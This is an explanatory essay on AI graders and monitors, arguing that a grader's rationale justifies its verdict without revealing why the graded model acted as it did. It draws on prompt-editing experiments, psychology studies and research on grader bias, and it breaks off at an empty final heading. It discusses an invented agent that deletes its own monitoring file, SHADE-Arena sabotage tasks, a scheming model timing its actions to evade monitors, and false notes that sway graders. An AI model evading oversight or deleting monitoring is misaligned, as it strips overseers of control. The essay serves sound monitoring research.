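# AI graders' rationales and the causes of the graded model's behaviour

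## What does a grader's rationale claim, and what would explain the graded model?

A grader is a large language model that evaluates the output of another model, the graded model. Developers also call it an LLM judge, or a monitor when it watches for misconduct. It reads a transcript of what the graded model received and produced, then returns a verdict, such as a score, a ranking or a flag. Usually it also writes a rationale, which gives reasons for the verdict. People who read rationales often want to know why the graded model behaved as it did. A rationale tends to look like an explanation of that behaviour, and sometimes it is, but it can give a good reason for a low score without identifying what caused the mistake.

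### A misread function

A prompt asked Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, to explain a 50-line animation script. A helper function in the script, randomNum(max, min), draws a random whole number from 0 to max − 1 and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma wrote that it returns values from 2 to 9. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, found this case with an automated pipeline that edits prompts and samples new responses. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses to the original prompt, and in 1 of 30 when the pipeline renamed the two parameters to a and b and left the rest of the code unchanged.

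Suppose a grader had marked one of the 26 bad responses. Its rationale might read like this (the example is invented): "The response gives the range as 2 to 9, but the function returns 2 to 11. The model failed to trace the arithmetic. Accuracy: 2 out of 5." This justifies a low mark, because the range is wrong, which anyone can check, and the response's explanation would mislead a user who relied on it. But the second sentence reads as a diagnosis, and it doesn't fit the evidence. Renaming the two parameters to a and b removed the error almost completely, though the arithmetic stayed the same. If Gemma couldn't do the sum, or skipped it, it should have made the error about as often with the renamed function.

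The diagnosis is probably false. According to the full report on the case, Gemma works through the steps correctly (multiply by max, round down, add min) and then gives a range that contradicts them. Yet the claim that Gemma relies on the names "rather than tracing the arithmetic" is so easy to write that it appears in a shortened explanation elsewhere in the same paper, next to the experimental results.

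Further edits showed that the error depends on the pair of names. Gemma got the range right about 83% of the time when only max was renamed, and about 93% when only min was. Calling the parameters "upper" and "lower" brought the error back in about 57% of responses. The rest of the script wasn't needed to produce it, since Gemma made the mistake about 93% of the time when it saw the function alone. Adding a comment that explained each parameter only lowered the error rate from about 87% to 73%. A grader reading a single transcript doesn't have the results of these edits.

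### How a grader works

A grader's input is a prompt that contains instructions, the transcript and usually a rubric (a list of criteria). In a typical template, from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the grader has to write a step-by-step analysis of a response before rating it from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) studies a more elaborate set-up on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark built from 500 difficult user queries. The grader compares two responses on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, with a brief justification for each. It then considers how much weight each criterion should get and picks one of five overall labels, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. Some graders also read the graded model's chain of thought, the reasoning text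 a model writes before its answer. The template in the *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) contains the question, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, with instructions to give a short justification before each yes or no.

A grader can write its rationale before or after its verdict. *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023) tried both orders with ChatGPT and found neither significantly better. *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement* (2024) found that putting the analysis first gave better results on 85% of its measures, and that reasons written after the rating did not always match it. Writing reasons can also affect the verdict. When *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) told graders to answer without explaining, their judgments became less consistent. A language model produces text from left to right,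 so a rationale written after the verdict cannot have helped to produce it. A rationale written before the verdict may have helped, though graders do not always follow their own stated reasons.

The order makes no difference to the graded model, because it had already finished. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment in which language models sat a graduate economics exam, ran its grader in a fresh conversation after each contestant was done, with no memory of the model under test. An ordinary grader has the text but not the computation that produced it, and it cannot go back and try a different prompt. It may not even have the graded model's input. In *MA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for operational planning, the grader scores a finished brief against a rubric and is not given the packet of scenario material. This is a sensible way to keep the grader's own reading of the scenario from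 affecting the marks, but it also means the grader cannot identify which detail in the packet caused a plan to go wrong.

Developers also use graders outside benchmarks. In training, the verdict serves as a reward signal, and the grader often gives no reasons. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) includes a grading prompt that asks only for a whole number from 0 to 9. A reward model, trained on preference data to output a single number, usually gives no textual explanation either, as *JudgeStealer* (2026) points out. In safety work, graders check the actions of autonomous agents against the behaviour their developers want, a use that *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists among the main ones. Engineers also read rationales to debug their models, and the temptation to treat rationales as diagnoses is probably strongest there.

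### Four questions about one response

Much of the confusion comes from asking "why?" about a graded response without settling which of several questions is meant. At least four are in play:

- Was the output good? Gemma's was not, and running the function is enough to establish that.
- Why did the grader give this verdict? Perhaps it noticed the wrong range. Perhaps it only noticed a mismatch with a reference answer, or disliked the style. Finding out takes experiments on the grader.
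- Which features of the input drove the output? For randomNum, the two parameter names together. Finding that out took experiments on Gemma's prompt.
- Which internal computation produced the output? Nobody knows for randomNum. Renaming parameters changes what goes into the network and leaves its inner workings unexamined.

Philosophers draw similar distinctions about human action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax may reduce child obesity, which is a reason in its favour. But the government may have introduced it because some of its members own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. The health benefit would then justify the tax but would not have motivated the government to impose it. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, whom the entry quotes, holds that people are using one notion of a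 reason to answer two questions, not referring to two sorts of reason. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for automated decisions: an explanation describes how a decision was made, while a justification gives reasons meant to make it acceptable.

In the tax example, the government's justification and its hidden motive concern the same act. A grader's rationale, however, justifies the grader's verdict, while the reader wants to know why Gemma acted as it did. So even if the grader's stated reasons did produce its verdict, the grader could still be wrong about Gemma.

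### Faithful, plausible, and after the fact

An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the output it explains, so a claim of faithfulness must specify the output. "Gemma misstates the range because the names max and min suggest its limits" is faithful to Gemma's error, as far as the renaming experiments show. A grader's rationale such as "I gave a low mark because the range is wrong" may be faithful to the grader's verdict, but it doesn't explain what produced Gemma's error.

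Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, attempt a formal version for graders. Let $X$ be the relevant evidence in the texts, $r$ the grader's ranking and $e$ its explanation. They count the explanation as faithful if

$$\Pr(r \mid X, e) = \Pr(r \mid X),$$

so that once the evidence is known, the explanation adds no information about the ranking. The idea is to rule out hidden influences, such as a label showing who wrote a text. As a definition the equation is a loose fit. A grader that attached the same irrelevant sentence to every ranking would satisfy it. A grader whose rankings vary from run to run, and whose explanations accurately track the variation, would not. Tapwal and colleagues do not try to verify the equation directly; they change the labels and measure whether rankings and explanations move.

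An explanation is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. "Failed to trace the arithmetic" is very plausible because it fits the wrong answer and people make that kind of slip. It is hard to tell plausibility from faithfulness just by reading an explanation. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) uses a grader to score explanations for faithfulness, which the grader's instructions describe as "matching the model's behavior, not about writing a persuasive story". But the grader gets only the prompt, the output and the explanation, and one of its criteria is a coherent causal story, on which the invented diagnosis of Gemma could score well.

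Post-hoc rationalization is a justification written to fit an output that something else produced. *When Rubrics Change* (2026), a study of essay scoring, contains a very pure case, in which a model writes justifications for use as training data. The model is given an essay and its correct proficiency level, and is told to justify that level with evidence from the essay and not to question it. Every line of the justification may be accurate about the essay, but the justification cannot be the source of the level, because the level was fixed before the model began writing.

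If asked about its mistake on randomNum, Gemma might say that it noticed the odd range but kept quiet about a possible bug to be helpful. Karvonen and colleagues tested roughly this idea by telling Gemma explicitly to look for bugs. The error rate halved, but Gemma still misdescribed the range about 43% of the time. They list the idea as refuted, which is a little strong given the improvement. Still, a model that was only being tactful should have described the range correctly once it was asked to look for bugs.

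The last two terms distinguish levels of explanation. A behavioural explanation is a claim about which features of the input or situation drive a behaviour. An example is "Names that suggest limits trigger the range error", which makes predictions that anyone who can run Gemma can check. A mechanistic explanation is a claim about which internal computations produce the behaviour. For randomNum, it might identify where in the network information about the parameter names displaces the result of the worked steps, if that is what happens. Karvonen and colleagues restrict themselves to behavioural claims, yet their report on the case also describes a "semantic prior" that "overrides" Gemma's mathematical reasoning. That is a mechanistic claim, and prompt edits do not establish it. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) makes the same distinction for automated essay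 scoring. A simple model that reproduces a complex model's scores can support conclusions about how the complex model behaves, but not about its internal reasoning.

### Why a rationale looks like a diagnosis

It is still understandable to read a rationale as an account of the graded model, partly because graders, like human examiners, use causal and psychological words such as "because", "ignored", "overlooked" and "tried to". "The response ignored the second constraint" can mean simply that the response does not meet the constraint, which a reader can check against the text. It can also mean that the model saw the constraint and disregarded it, or that it never took the constraint in. The grader needs only the first of these to be true to justify its mark.

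Evaluation tools also encourage people to treat a grader's rationales as explanations of the graded model's behaviour. *LLM Comparator* (Kahng, Wexler and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google program that groups the rationales from thousands of comparisons into themes, such as "is more concise", and presents them as showing why one model does better than another. The paper's design notes more carefully ask why the grader says that one model is better. In a user study, one engineer noticed that the new model answered a coding request with bare code while the older one added explanations, and suspected a specific change the team had made to the model. The tool then displayed a theme called "Provide clear explanations", with many more counts for the older model. This was useful evidence that the difference was real and common, but it was no evidence about whether the team's change had caused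 it. Testing that would have required comparing versions of the model with and without the change.

The confusion is understandable because much of what graders write about transcripts is true. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reproduces comments on one answer to a Thai bar-exam question. The model Claude 4.6 Opus wrote that the answer invokes Section 1023 of the law but does not cite Section 1023/1, the good-faith exception that decides the case. Two human examiners noticed the same omission, but they gave the answer 1 and 7 points, while Claude gave it 5.5. None of them could tell from the answer why the section was missing. The candidate may not have known it, or may have thought it too obvious to name.

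Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, measured how often graders get this kind of fact right. They built pairs of answers in which one contained a planted error, and checked whether a grader that picked the better answer also identified the relevant error or point of comparison, rather than just restating its choice. On a hard subset, five of the seven graders did so in at least two thirds of the cases they judged correctly. The best, Claude Haiku 4.5, did so in about 92%, and the weakest, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in about 44%, though the samples were small and the margins of error wide. So a rationale can be a decent guide to what is wrong with an answer. Unusually, the cause of the flaws is also known. GPT-4o wrote the bad answers because the researchers had instructed it to insert a particular type of error. The graders never saw that instruction, and a rationale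 could identify the error precisely without any hint of the instruction.

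## Why can a correct grade come with a wrong cause?

Like the graders in that experiment, most graders can find the evidence for a grade in the transcript, but much of what caused the model's behaviour doesn't appear there.

In an invented example, an agent told to speed up a slow service makes some sensible changes but also deletes a file that monitors its own actions. A grader flags the run and writes, "The agent removed the monitoring file to escape oversight." The flag is correct because nobody had authorised the deletion, but the stated motive may be wrong. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an Alignment Forum post about investigating such incidents, opens with a similar case and notes that the model may simply have been confused, for instance because it was trying to reduce latency. The cause affects which fix will work. A filter that holds back destructive commands until a user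 approves them should be enough for a confused model, but a model trying to escape monitoring will look for a way round the filter.

### What a rationale can depend on

The grader produces its rationale, $R$, from the transcript $T$, the rubric $B$ and its prior knowledge $K$, which includes whatever it learned in training. Random sampling also plays a part, but that randomness has nothing to do with the agent. Let $H$ stand for the hidden state of this particular run, meaning whatever in the agent's computation led it to delete the file. $H$ affected the transcript, and it had no other way to affect the rationale. So for anyone who already has $T$, $B$ and $K$,

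$$\Pr(H \mid T, B, K, R) = \Pr(H \mid T, B, K).$$

Statisticians call this conditional independence, which means that given the transcript $T$, the rubric $B$ and the grader's knowledge $K$, the rationale $R$ adds no information about the hidden state $H$. In a causal graph, the task and $H$ would have arrows to $T$, and $T$, $B$ and $K$ would have arrows to $R$, but there would be no arrow directly from $H$ to $R$. The agent and the grader may have learned from much the same text, which would also connect $H$ and $R$, but that path runs through $K$, so holding $K$ fixed blocks it.

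The equation describes an ideal reader, who has already extracted all the information in the transcript. Real readers skim, so someone with a 300-page log may learn from the rationale that the agent hit an error message just before the deletion. That could be a valuable clue, but it was already in the log, where the reader can check it. A grader could agree with expert examiners on every verdict, because verdicts depend on $T$ and $B$, and still be no better at naming causes than its prior knowledge allows.

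Some exceptions arise because the reader lacks $K$. If the grader knows that this agent's model family tends to delete files that look like clutter, its rationale can give the reader a useful base rate, but no evidence about this particular run. A grader that shares the agent's weights may misread an ambiguous instruction the same way the agent did, so its reading is a clue to the agent's (whether models can explain themselves better than outsiders can is an empirical question). In both cases the equation still holds for a reader who has $K$. It fails when the grader can run experiments, because the results are evidence about $H$ that the original transcript did not contain.

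### The deleted file in numbers

Suppose confusion and intent are the only possible explanations. By intent is meant that the agent knew it was going against the user's wishes and went ahead. Give confusion a prior probability of 0.9 and intent 0.1, and suppose that both make this exact transcript equally likely. (All the numbers are invented.) Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of the likelihoods:

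$$\frac{\Pr(\text{confusion}\mid T)}{\Pr(\text{intent}\mid T)} = \frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{\Pr(T\mid\text{confusion})}{\Pr(T\mid\text{intent})} = 9 \times 1 = 9.$$

The probabilities stay at 0.9 and 0.1 however carefully the grader reads the transcript. A grader that always named confusion as the cause would be right in nine out of ten such cases without learning anything about the cause from the transcripts.

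Suppose we clarify the instruction, for example by adding that monitoring files must stay in place, and rerun the agent from the same starting point. Assume that a confused agent would still delete the file with probability 0.1, and an agent acting on intent with probability 0.9. If the agent no longer deletes the file, the odds in favour of confusion become 9 × (0.9 / 0.1), or 81 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.99. If it still does, the odds become 9 × (0.1 / 0.9), or 1 to 1, which is a probability of 0.5 for each explanation. A single rerun can therefore make confusion nearly certain here, but it can't make intent the more likely explanation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* also predicts that showing misalignment will be harder than ruling it out, because reasonable observers will start out sceptical.

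The result depends on the accuracy of the 0.1 and the 0.9. The added sentence might alert the agent that someone is checking for this behaviour, and an agent that wants to escape oversight could then avoid the deletion. The post lists such side effects among the common faults of these experiments. If such an agent repeats the deletion in only half of the reruns, a rerun without the deletion raises the probability of confusion to about 0.94, and a rerun with it lowers that probability only to about 0.64.

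A transcript can contain real clues. Suppose the agent remarked that the file "looks like old debug output", and that such a remark is three times as likely if the agent was confused as if it acted intentionally. The remark then raises the odds of confusion from 9 to 1 to 27 to 1, a probability of about 0.96. The grader quotes the remark and concludes that the agent was confused. A reader who treats this conclusion as further evidence and multiplies by three again counts the remark twice, and ends up at 81 to 1, as confident as someone who ran the experiment.

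The post describes an attempt to create nearly equal likelihoods on purpose, using a payment task from SHADE-Arena, a set of tests in which a model has a harmful side task along with its main one. The main task is to pay back a friend whose address begins "jack.thompson". One model is also instructed to send money to "jack.thompsom". A second model just pays the friend, and the researchers then edit its context so that "thompson" reads "thompsom" throughout. Both records now contain a payment to the wrong address, but only the first model set out to make it. The challenge is to write a report that incriminates the first model and clears the second. The post calls this set-up "hacky", but it is a fair picture of the problem.

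### Reasons for the grade and reasons for the act

The distinction behind the sugar-tax example also applies to the phrase "to escape oversight". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a reason normative if a well-informed, impartial observer would judge that it favours or justifies an action, and motivating if the agent takes it to favour the action and it guides her in acting. A grader with a rubric is supposed to be something like that observer. It can justify its flag by pointing out that the file was part of the oversight system and that nobody had approved its removal. Both facts count against the deletion whether or not they played any part in the agent's processing.

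An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes Galahad, who is doing something pointless because he mistakenly thinks it is an effective way to achieve his indefensible ends. No reasons justify what he is doing, but the reasons he takes himself to have explain it. A critic could correctly list everything wrong with Galahad's project and never mention the false belief that keeps him at it. Graders can make the same omission when they assess bad outputs. A model often makes a mistake because it was relying on something false, such as "this file is clutter", while the grader works from what is true. A grader that knows the file was for monitoring can easily write as though the agent had known it too.

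### Shared theories about causes

People also make this kind of mistake about themselves. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people asked why they did something often judge which causes would be plausible, using theories they share with the people around them, instead of consulting any memory of the process.

In the best-known experiment, 52 passers-by in a shop compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position when interviewers asked for their reasons. Virtually everyone denied that position could have mattered when asked about it directly. In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and then answered questions such as naming a detergent. On average, memorising the pairs doubled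 the frequency of the target answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

Nisbett and Wilson also drew on a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, whose subjects had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and they typically thought of making a pendulum within 45 seconds. Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the hint. Some subjects had first seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of these subjects credited it and denied that the real hint had helped.

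A study by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows comes closest to a grader's situation. Women read a long file on an applicant for a crisis counsellor job. The researchers varied five details: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, as academically outstanding, as having spilled coffee at the interview and as having been in a car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and reported how much each detail had influenced each rating. Observers who had never seen the file guessed the influences from one-line descriptions. The correlations were as follows.

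| Rating | Readers' reports with observers' guesses | Readers' reports with actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

On the intelligence rating, where everyone knows what ought to count, the readers were right, and so were the observers (0.98). On the other three ratings, the readers' reports were close to worthless, but the observers still agreed with them. Their agreement was a sign that both groups held the same theory, but it was almost no evidence that the theory fitted the case. If graders have picked up similar theories from human writing, which seems likely, then a causal claim can seem obvious to the reader, and three other graders can endorse it, without either being evidence about the agent.

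Readers may also be unable to tell from an explanation's wording that it gives the wrong cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments by Petter Johansson and colleagues in which participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. On some trials the experimenters secretly swapped the photographs before asking for reasons, and participants noticed only 28% of the swaps. One man who had chosen a dark-haired woman said he had picked the face in front of him "because I love blondes". The researchers found no systematic difference in confidence, emotion, detail, length or complexity between explanations of real and swapped choices.

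### The replies to Nisbett and Wilson

Nisbett and Wilson conceded that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, that some subjects may have denied an influence to avoid looking silly, and that the experiments did not show that people could never be accurate. Smith and Miller, in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978), objected that the thesis was unfalsifiable as stated and that it defined causes in a way that ruled out access to them. They also argued that several of the studies used the wrong statistical tests, and their reanalysis of the job-applicant data found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own processes. They thought it more useful to ask when people have such access than whether they do. The psychologists Ericsson and Simon later worked on a version of that question, and Von Eckhardt (2017), in *Introspection, psychology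 of*, credits them with a model of the conditions under which introspective reports are reliable.

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, attack the stocking experiment itself. Position correlated with people's choices but may not have caused them. Shoppers may have compared the pairs from left to right, in which case the order of inspection affected their choices, and they were less wrong to deny that position mattered. (Nisbett and Wilson had themselves suggested that a habit of "shopping around" might favour the later pairs.) It's a good objection, and it also applies to experiments on language models, where an edit can change a behaviour even if the experimenter has described the relevant feature incorrectly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects instead that the stocking case tests knowledge of what caused a decision, not introspection of the deciding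 itself. That may defend introspection, but it doesn't help readers of a rationale, who want to know the cause.

The most serious challenge to Nisbett and Wilson's claim that self-reports are no better than observers' guesses is *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, that differed on nine attributes, and then reported how much weight they had given to each attribute. The correlation between these reports and weights estimated from the choices averaged 0.80 in the first study of homes and 0.57 for films. For observers who saw all of a participant's choices and earned a bonus for accuracy, the correlations were about 0.63 and 0.32. So people do know something about their own choices that a well-informed outsider doesn't, at least when the attributes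 are laid out in front of them and they know to pay attention to how they choose. This doesn't make a grader's rationale more trustworthy, though, because the grader is an observer of the model it grades.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, psychologists and philosophers now tend to accept that people have a smaller advantage in knowing the causes of their own behaviour than laypeople assume. The argument about graders depends only on the finding that a plausible causal explanation can be widely accepted and still be wrong, and none of the replies overturns that finding.

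### When behaviour does reveal its cause

People routinely infer the causes of behaviour, and they are often right. In an example from Nisbett and Wilson, a stranger walks up to a man and hits him. The man will say he dislikes the stranger because of the blow, and a bystander would say the same. Nisbett and Wilson expect causal reports to be accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible and there are few other plausible causes. Hardly anything besides the blow could explain the man's dislike, but a deleted monitoring file has at least two good explanations.

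A lot of people's everyday success in explaining behaviour also depends on seeing more than one occasion. When a friend praises a western, we can tell whether the film or his taste is the reason by considering whether he likes all westerns and whether other people liked this one. Such comparisons amount to informal experiments. A grader usually has only one run to go on, whereas the observers in the study by Morris and colleagues had 100 choices, with attributes the researchers had deliberately varied, and still got only moderately close.

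A grader's prior expectations also affect which cause it names, and good expectations come from feedback. A mechanic who blames the ignition soon finds out whether replacing a part fixes the car, but a grader that attributes a deletion to intent rarely learns whether it was right. Its knowledge of motives comes largely from text about people. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* warns that such expectations may not transfer to models, whose reasons can be odd by human standards. For example, one apparent deception by Claude Opus 4.5 turned out to stem from its treating planted search results as an attack. Human observers are biased too. According to Gilbert, Pelham and Krull (1988), people first identify an action, then infer something about the actor's character, and only afterwards correct for the situation. The first step can already assume a motive, as when an observer sees a man "cheating"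 rather than taking a card from his sleeve. A grader that begins with "the agent sabotaged its monitoring" has likewise assumed a motive before looking for the cause.

Sometimes, however, a single output does point to its cause, as with Gemma's error about randomNum. An arithmetic slip could have produced many different ranges, but Gemma answered 2 to 9, which is exactly what randomNum(10, 2) would return if the parameters named min and max really were the lower limit and an exclusive upper limit. An observant grader could have suspected the names from one transcript, without any reruns. The hypothesis would have been strong, because being misled by the names made Gemma's answer much more likely than an arithmetic slip did. Confirming it would still have taken the renaming experiments.

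Traces like that are most likely when a model makes an honest mistake and has no reason to hide it. As the post points out, a capable model that meant to escape oversight would have good reason to act where an innocent explanation was available. The better it chose when to act, the closer the likelihood ratio would come to 1.

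## Does the rationale explain even the grader's own verdict?

A rationale that is wrong about the graded model might still be a good account of the grade, since the same grader produced both. Researchers check this by planting a cue, which is a piece of input that shouldn't decide the verdict, and recording whether the verdict changes and whether the rationale mentions the cue. (Similar tests plant hints in exam questions to see whether a model's own chain of thought admits to using them.)

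### Swapping the labels

Marioriyad, Ghahroodi and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, gave six graders pairs of answers to the same prompt, with an invented label attached to each answer, for example one dating it to 2025 or 1950. They then swapped the two labels and asked for a new verdict on the same answers. Each test used 100 pairs of either factual answers from ELI5, a dataset of simple explanations from Reddit, or short stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark.

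For the dates, the shift is the difference between how often a grader picked the first answer when it was labelled 2025 and when it was labelled 1950. With 100 pairs, a shift of 30 points means that at least 30 verdicts changed. The mention rate is the percentage of rationales that mention the label. The table gives the shift and then the mention rate, for dates and for labels describing the writer as educated or uneducated.

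| Grader | Dates, factual answers | Dates, stories | Education, factual answers | Education, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 / 0 | 16 / 0 | 14 / 2.5 | 8 / 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 / 0 | 9 / 1 | 14 / 3.5 | 19 / 3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37 / 46 | 31 / 0 | 36 / 58 | 35 / 6.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 / 57 | 29 / 5 | 51 / 76 | 74 / 13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 37 / 0 | 71 / 0 | 32 / 3 | 65 / 1.5 |
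| Llama3-70B | 37 / 0 | 14 / 0 | 36 / 7 | 46 / 5.5 |

For dates on factual answers, at least 30 of GPT-4o's verdicts depended on the labels, and none of its rationales mentioned them. Qwen3-235B's mention rate of 57% is harder to interpret. It covers all the rationales, including those for verdicts that stayed the same, so it doesn't show how many of the changed verdicts had rationales that mentioned the labels.

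Mentioning a label doesn't prove that it influenced the verdict either. When the labels called the writers Black or White, Qwen mentioned the labels in 46% of its rationales on factual answers, but the shift was only 3 points. Someone who searched the rationales for bias would have suspected that Qwen relied on ethnicity and concluded that GPT-4o didn't rely on dates, and would probably have been wrong both times.

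A factual answer from 1950 may well be out of date, and a grader could reasonably mark it down for that. But even if that was the reason, the grader left it out of its rationale. It's also hard to see why the date should matter so much for a short story, where it shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 points. The graders may have left out the date partly because they had to give their choice first and a brief reason afterwards.

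### Newer graders

These six graders are old by now. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on nine kinds of bias. They sent every unaltered prompt twice, because a grader sometimes changes its verdict for no reason other than chance. Let $CR$ be the share of verdicts that stay the same on a plain repetition, and $RR$ the share that stay the same when the researchers add a cue. The effect of the cue beyond chance is then

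$$E = (1 - RR) - (1 - CR) = CR - RR.$$

Earlier graders were well known for changing their verdicts when the two answers swapped places, but the 2026 graders hardly did. For other cues, it isn't obvious which way a bias would go. An invented citation may lend an answer authority or raise doubts about it, so Lukassen and colleagues tried citations on the worse answer, where a grader that rewards them would go wrong, and on the better one, where a grader that distrusts them would. The measure $E$ is based only on verdicts, so it can't be used to determine whether the graders' explanations disclosed the influence of these cues.

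*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) examines rationales from GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by searching them for words about sources and citations. When an answer that displayed a source won, the rationales consistently described it as better supported, more traceable or more verifiable. So a rationale can describe a cue in flattering terms, such as "better supported", that sound like a finding about the content. Some rationales for ties, especially GPT-5.5's, mentioned the citation without treating it as a reason to prefer the answer. The paper distinguishes noticing a cue from using it, and sensibly doesn't treat the rationales as causal proof.

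A false note in the prompt can sway even a grader that can run its own checks. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, studied graders that can run code, query databases and inspect files after an agent has finished its task. They added a note to the prompt saying that a domain expert had reviewed the run and was confident that the agent had met all the requirements, or that it had left some unmet. The note always contradicted the verdict the grader had reached without it, and each verdict was the majority of three runs. Depending on the grader and the dataset, false notes overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts. Even when the note's writer admitted to having only skimmed the run, the note overturned about one in ten.

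In one example, an agent had to move 200 rows of data to a new database. The grader confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived whether or not it saw the note, but it passed the run without the note and failed it with the note. That evidence should have settled the question, though deferring to an expert can be reasonable in other cases.

Brown and colleagues tested how the wording of the note affected Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a grader. They varied one property at a time and counted how many more types of error the grader attributed to a failed run. Telling the grader that there was an error raised the count much more than only asking it to check for the error. "Definitely" had more effect than "might", and attributing the note to a domain expert had more effect than attributing it to an earlier LLM grader. A note that named a source but made no claim had about as much effect as a meaningless note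 of the same length.

In 67% to 75% of the two Claude graders' reversals from right to wrong, the grader investigated, stated the correct conclusion, and then overruled itself and agreed with the note, as in the database example. The evidence for these percentages is weaker than the evidence for the reversals, because another language model sorted the reversals into types by comparing runs with and without the note. A label like "over-trust" is therefore one model's reading of another model's transcript. Brown and colleagues also attribute the reversals to "motivated deference", but their experiment shows that the note changed the verdicts and doesn't establish a motive.

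### Finding a step to blame

Graders can also give a specific diagnosis that nothing in the graded text supports. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark. The solutions were written by three models as numbered steps. Physicists and language models looked for the first false step in each solution, and the lead author settled disagreements. They found no false step in 130 solutions. Another 83 had a wrong final answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite a false step.

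The graders had to decide whether a solution contained an error and, if so, give the number of the first false step. A step number is a very short rationale, but it can be right or wrong. In one version of the task, the prompt also gave the correct final answer and described it as known to be correct. The researchers then replaced this reference answer for 50 clean solutions with a wrong one that another model had given to the same question, leaving the solutions unchanged.

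Seven graders, including Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, flagged these clean solutions more often than before, by an average of 58 percentage points (95% confidence interval 45 to 70). In 199 cases, a grader passed a solution when it saw the true reference answer but flagged it when it saw the false one. In 165 of those cases (82.9%), the grader blamed a step inside the argument instead of the conclusion.

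The false reference answer contradicts the conclusion but doesn't show which step is faulty, and by the annotators' standard, none is. The same grader had accepted the same steps when the reference agreed with the conclusion. So if it now reports an error in, say, step 6, a flaw in that step can't have caused the verdict. The mismatch with the reference caused it, and the grader then had to find a step to blame, so it chose a diagnosis that fit the verdict.

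The mismatch may instead have led the grader to reread the solution more critically, misjudge step 6, and only then flag the solution. In that case, the supposed error did help produce the verdict. But the report "first error: step 6" still omits the reference answer, without which the grader would have accepted step 6.

The 82.9% is not very striking. The solutions with errors typically had ten or more steps, and if the clean ones were about as long, a grader that picked a step at random would also pick one inside the argument most of the time. The important finding is that graders named a step as faulty in a sound argument they had just accepted.

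Yeadon and colleagues also ran the reverse test. For 82 solutions with a wrong final answer, they gave the graders that same wrong answer as the certified reference. The flag rate was 66 points lower than with a true reference and 39 points lower than with no reference. In 177 cases, a grader had identified the exact faulty step without a reference. Given the false reference, graders passed the solution in 98 of these cases (55.4%). Given a true reference, they passed it in only 2.

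False references also misled better graders. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of the faulty solutions when it had no reference and 19% when it had the matching false reference. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 84% to 27%.

Relying on the reference isn't irrational, as Yeadon and colleagues point out. If a grader has good reason to believe that a final answer is wrong, it should conclude that there is an error somewhere. But a reader who sees a step number assumes that the grader found the error by checking the physics. A program that only compared final answers with the true reference couldn't locate any errors, yet on this dataset it would have a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on faulty and clean solutions) of 0.888. The eight graders in the main experiment averaged 0.796 with the same information.

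The false alarms call for some caution because only 50 of the 130 clean solutions were suitable for that test, a few may contain errors that the annotators missed, and the researchers decided to analyse where the flags fell only after seeing the results. But false reference answers are a realistic problem. Of the 99 benchmark questions that the researchers examined closely, 16 had a reference answer they judged wrong or physically defective.

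### Same verdict, different reasons

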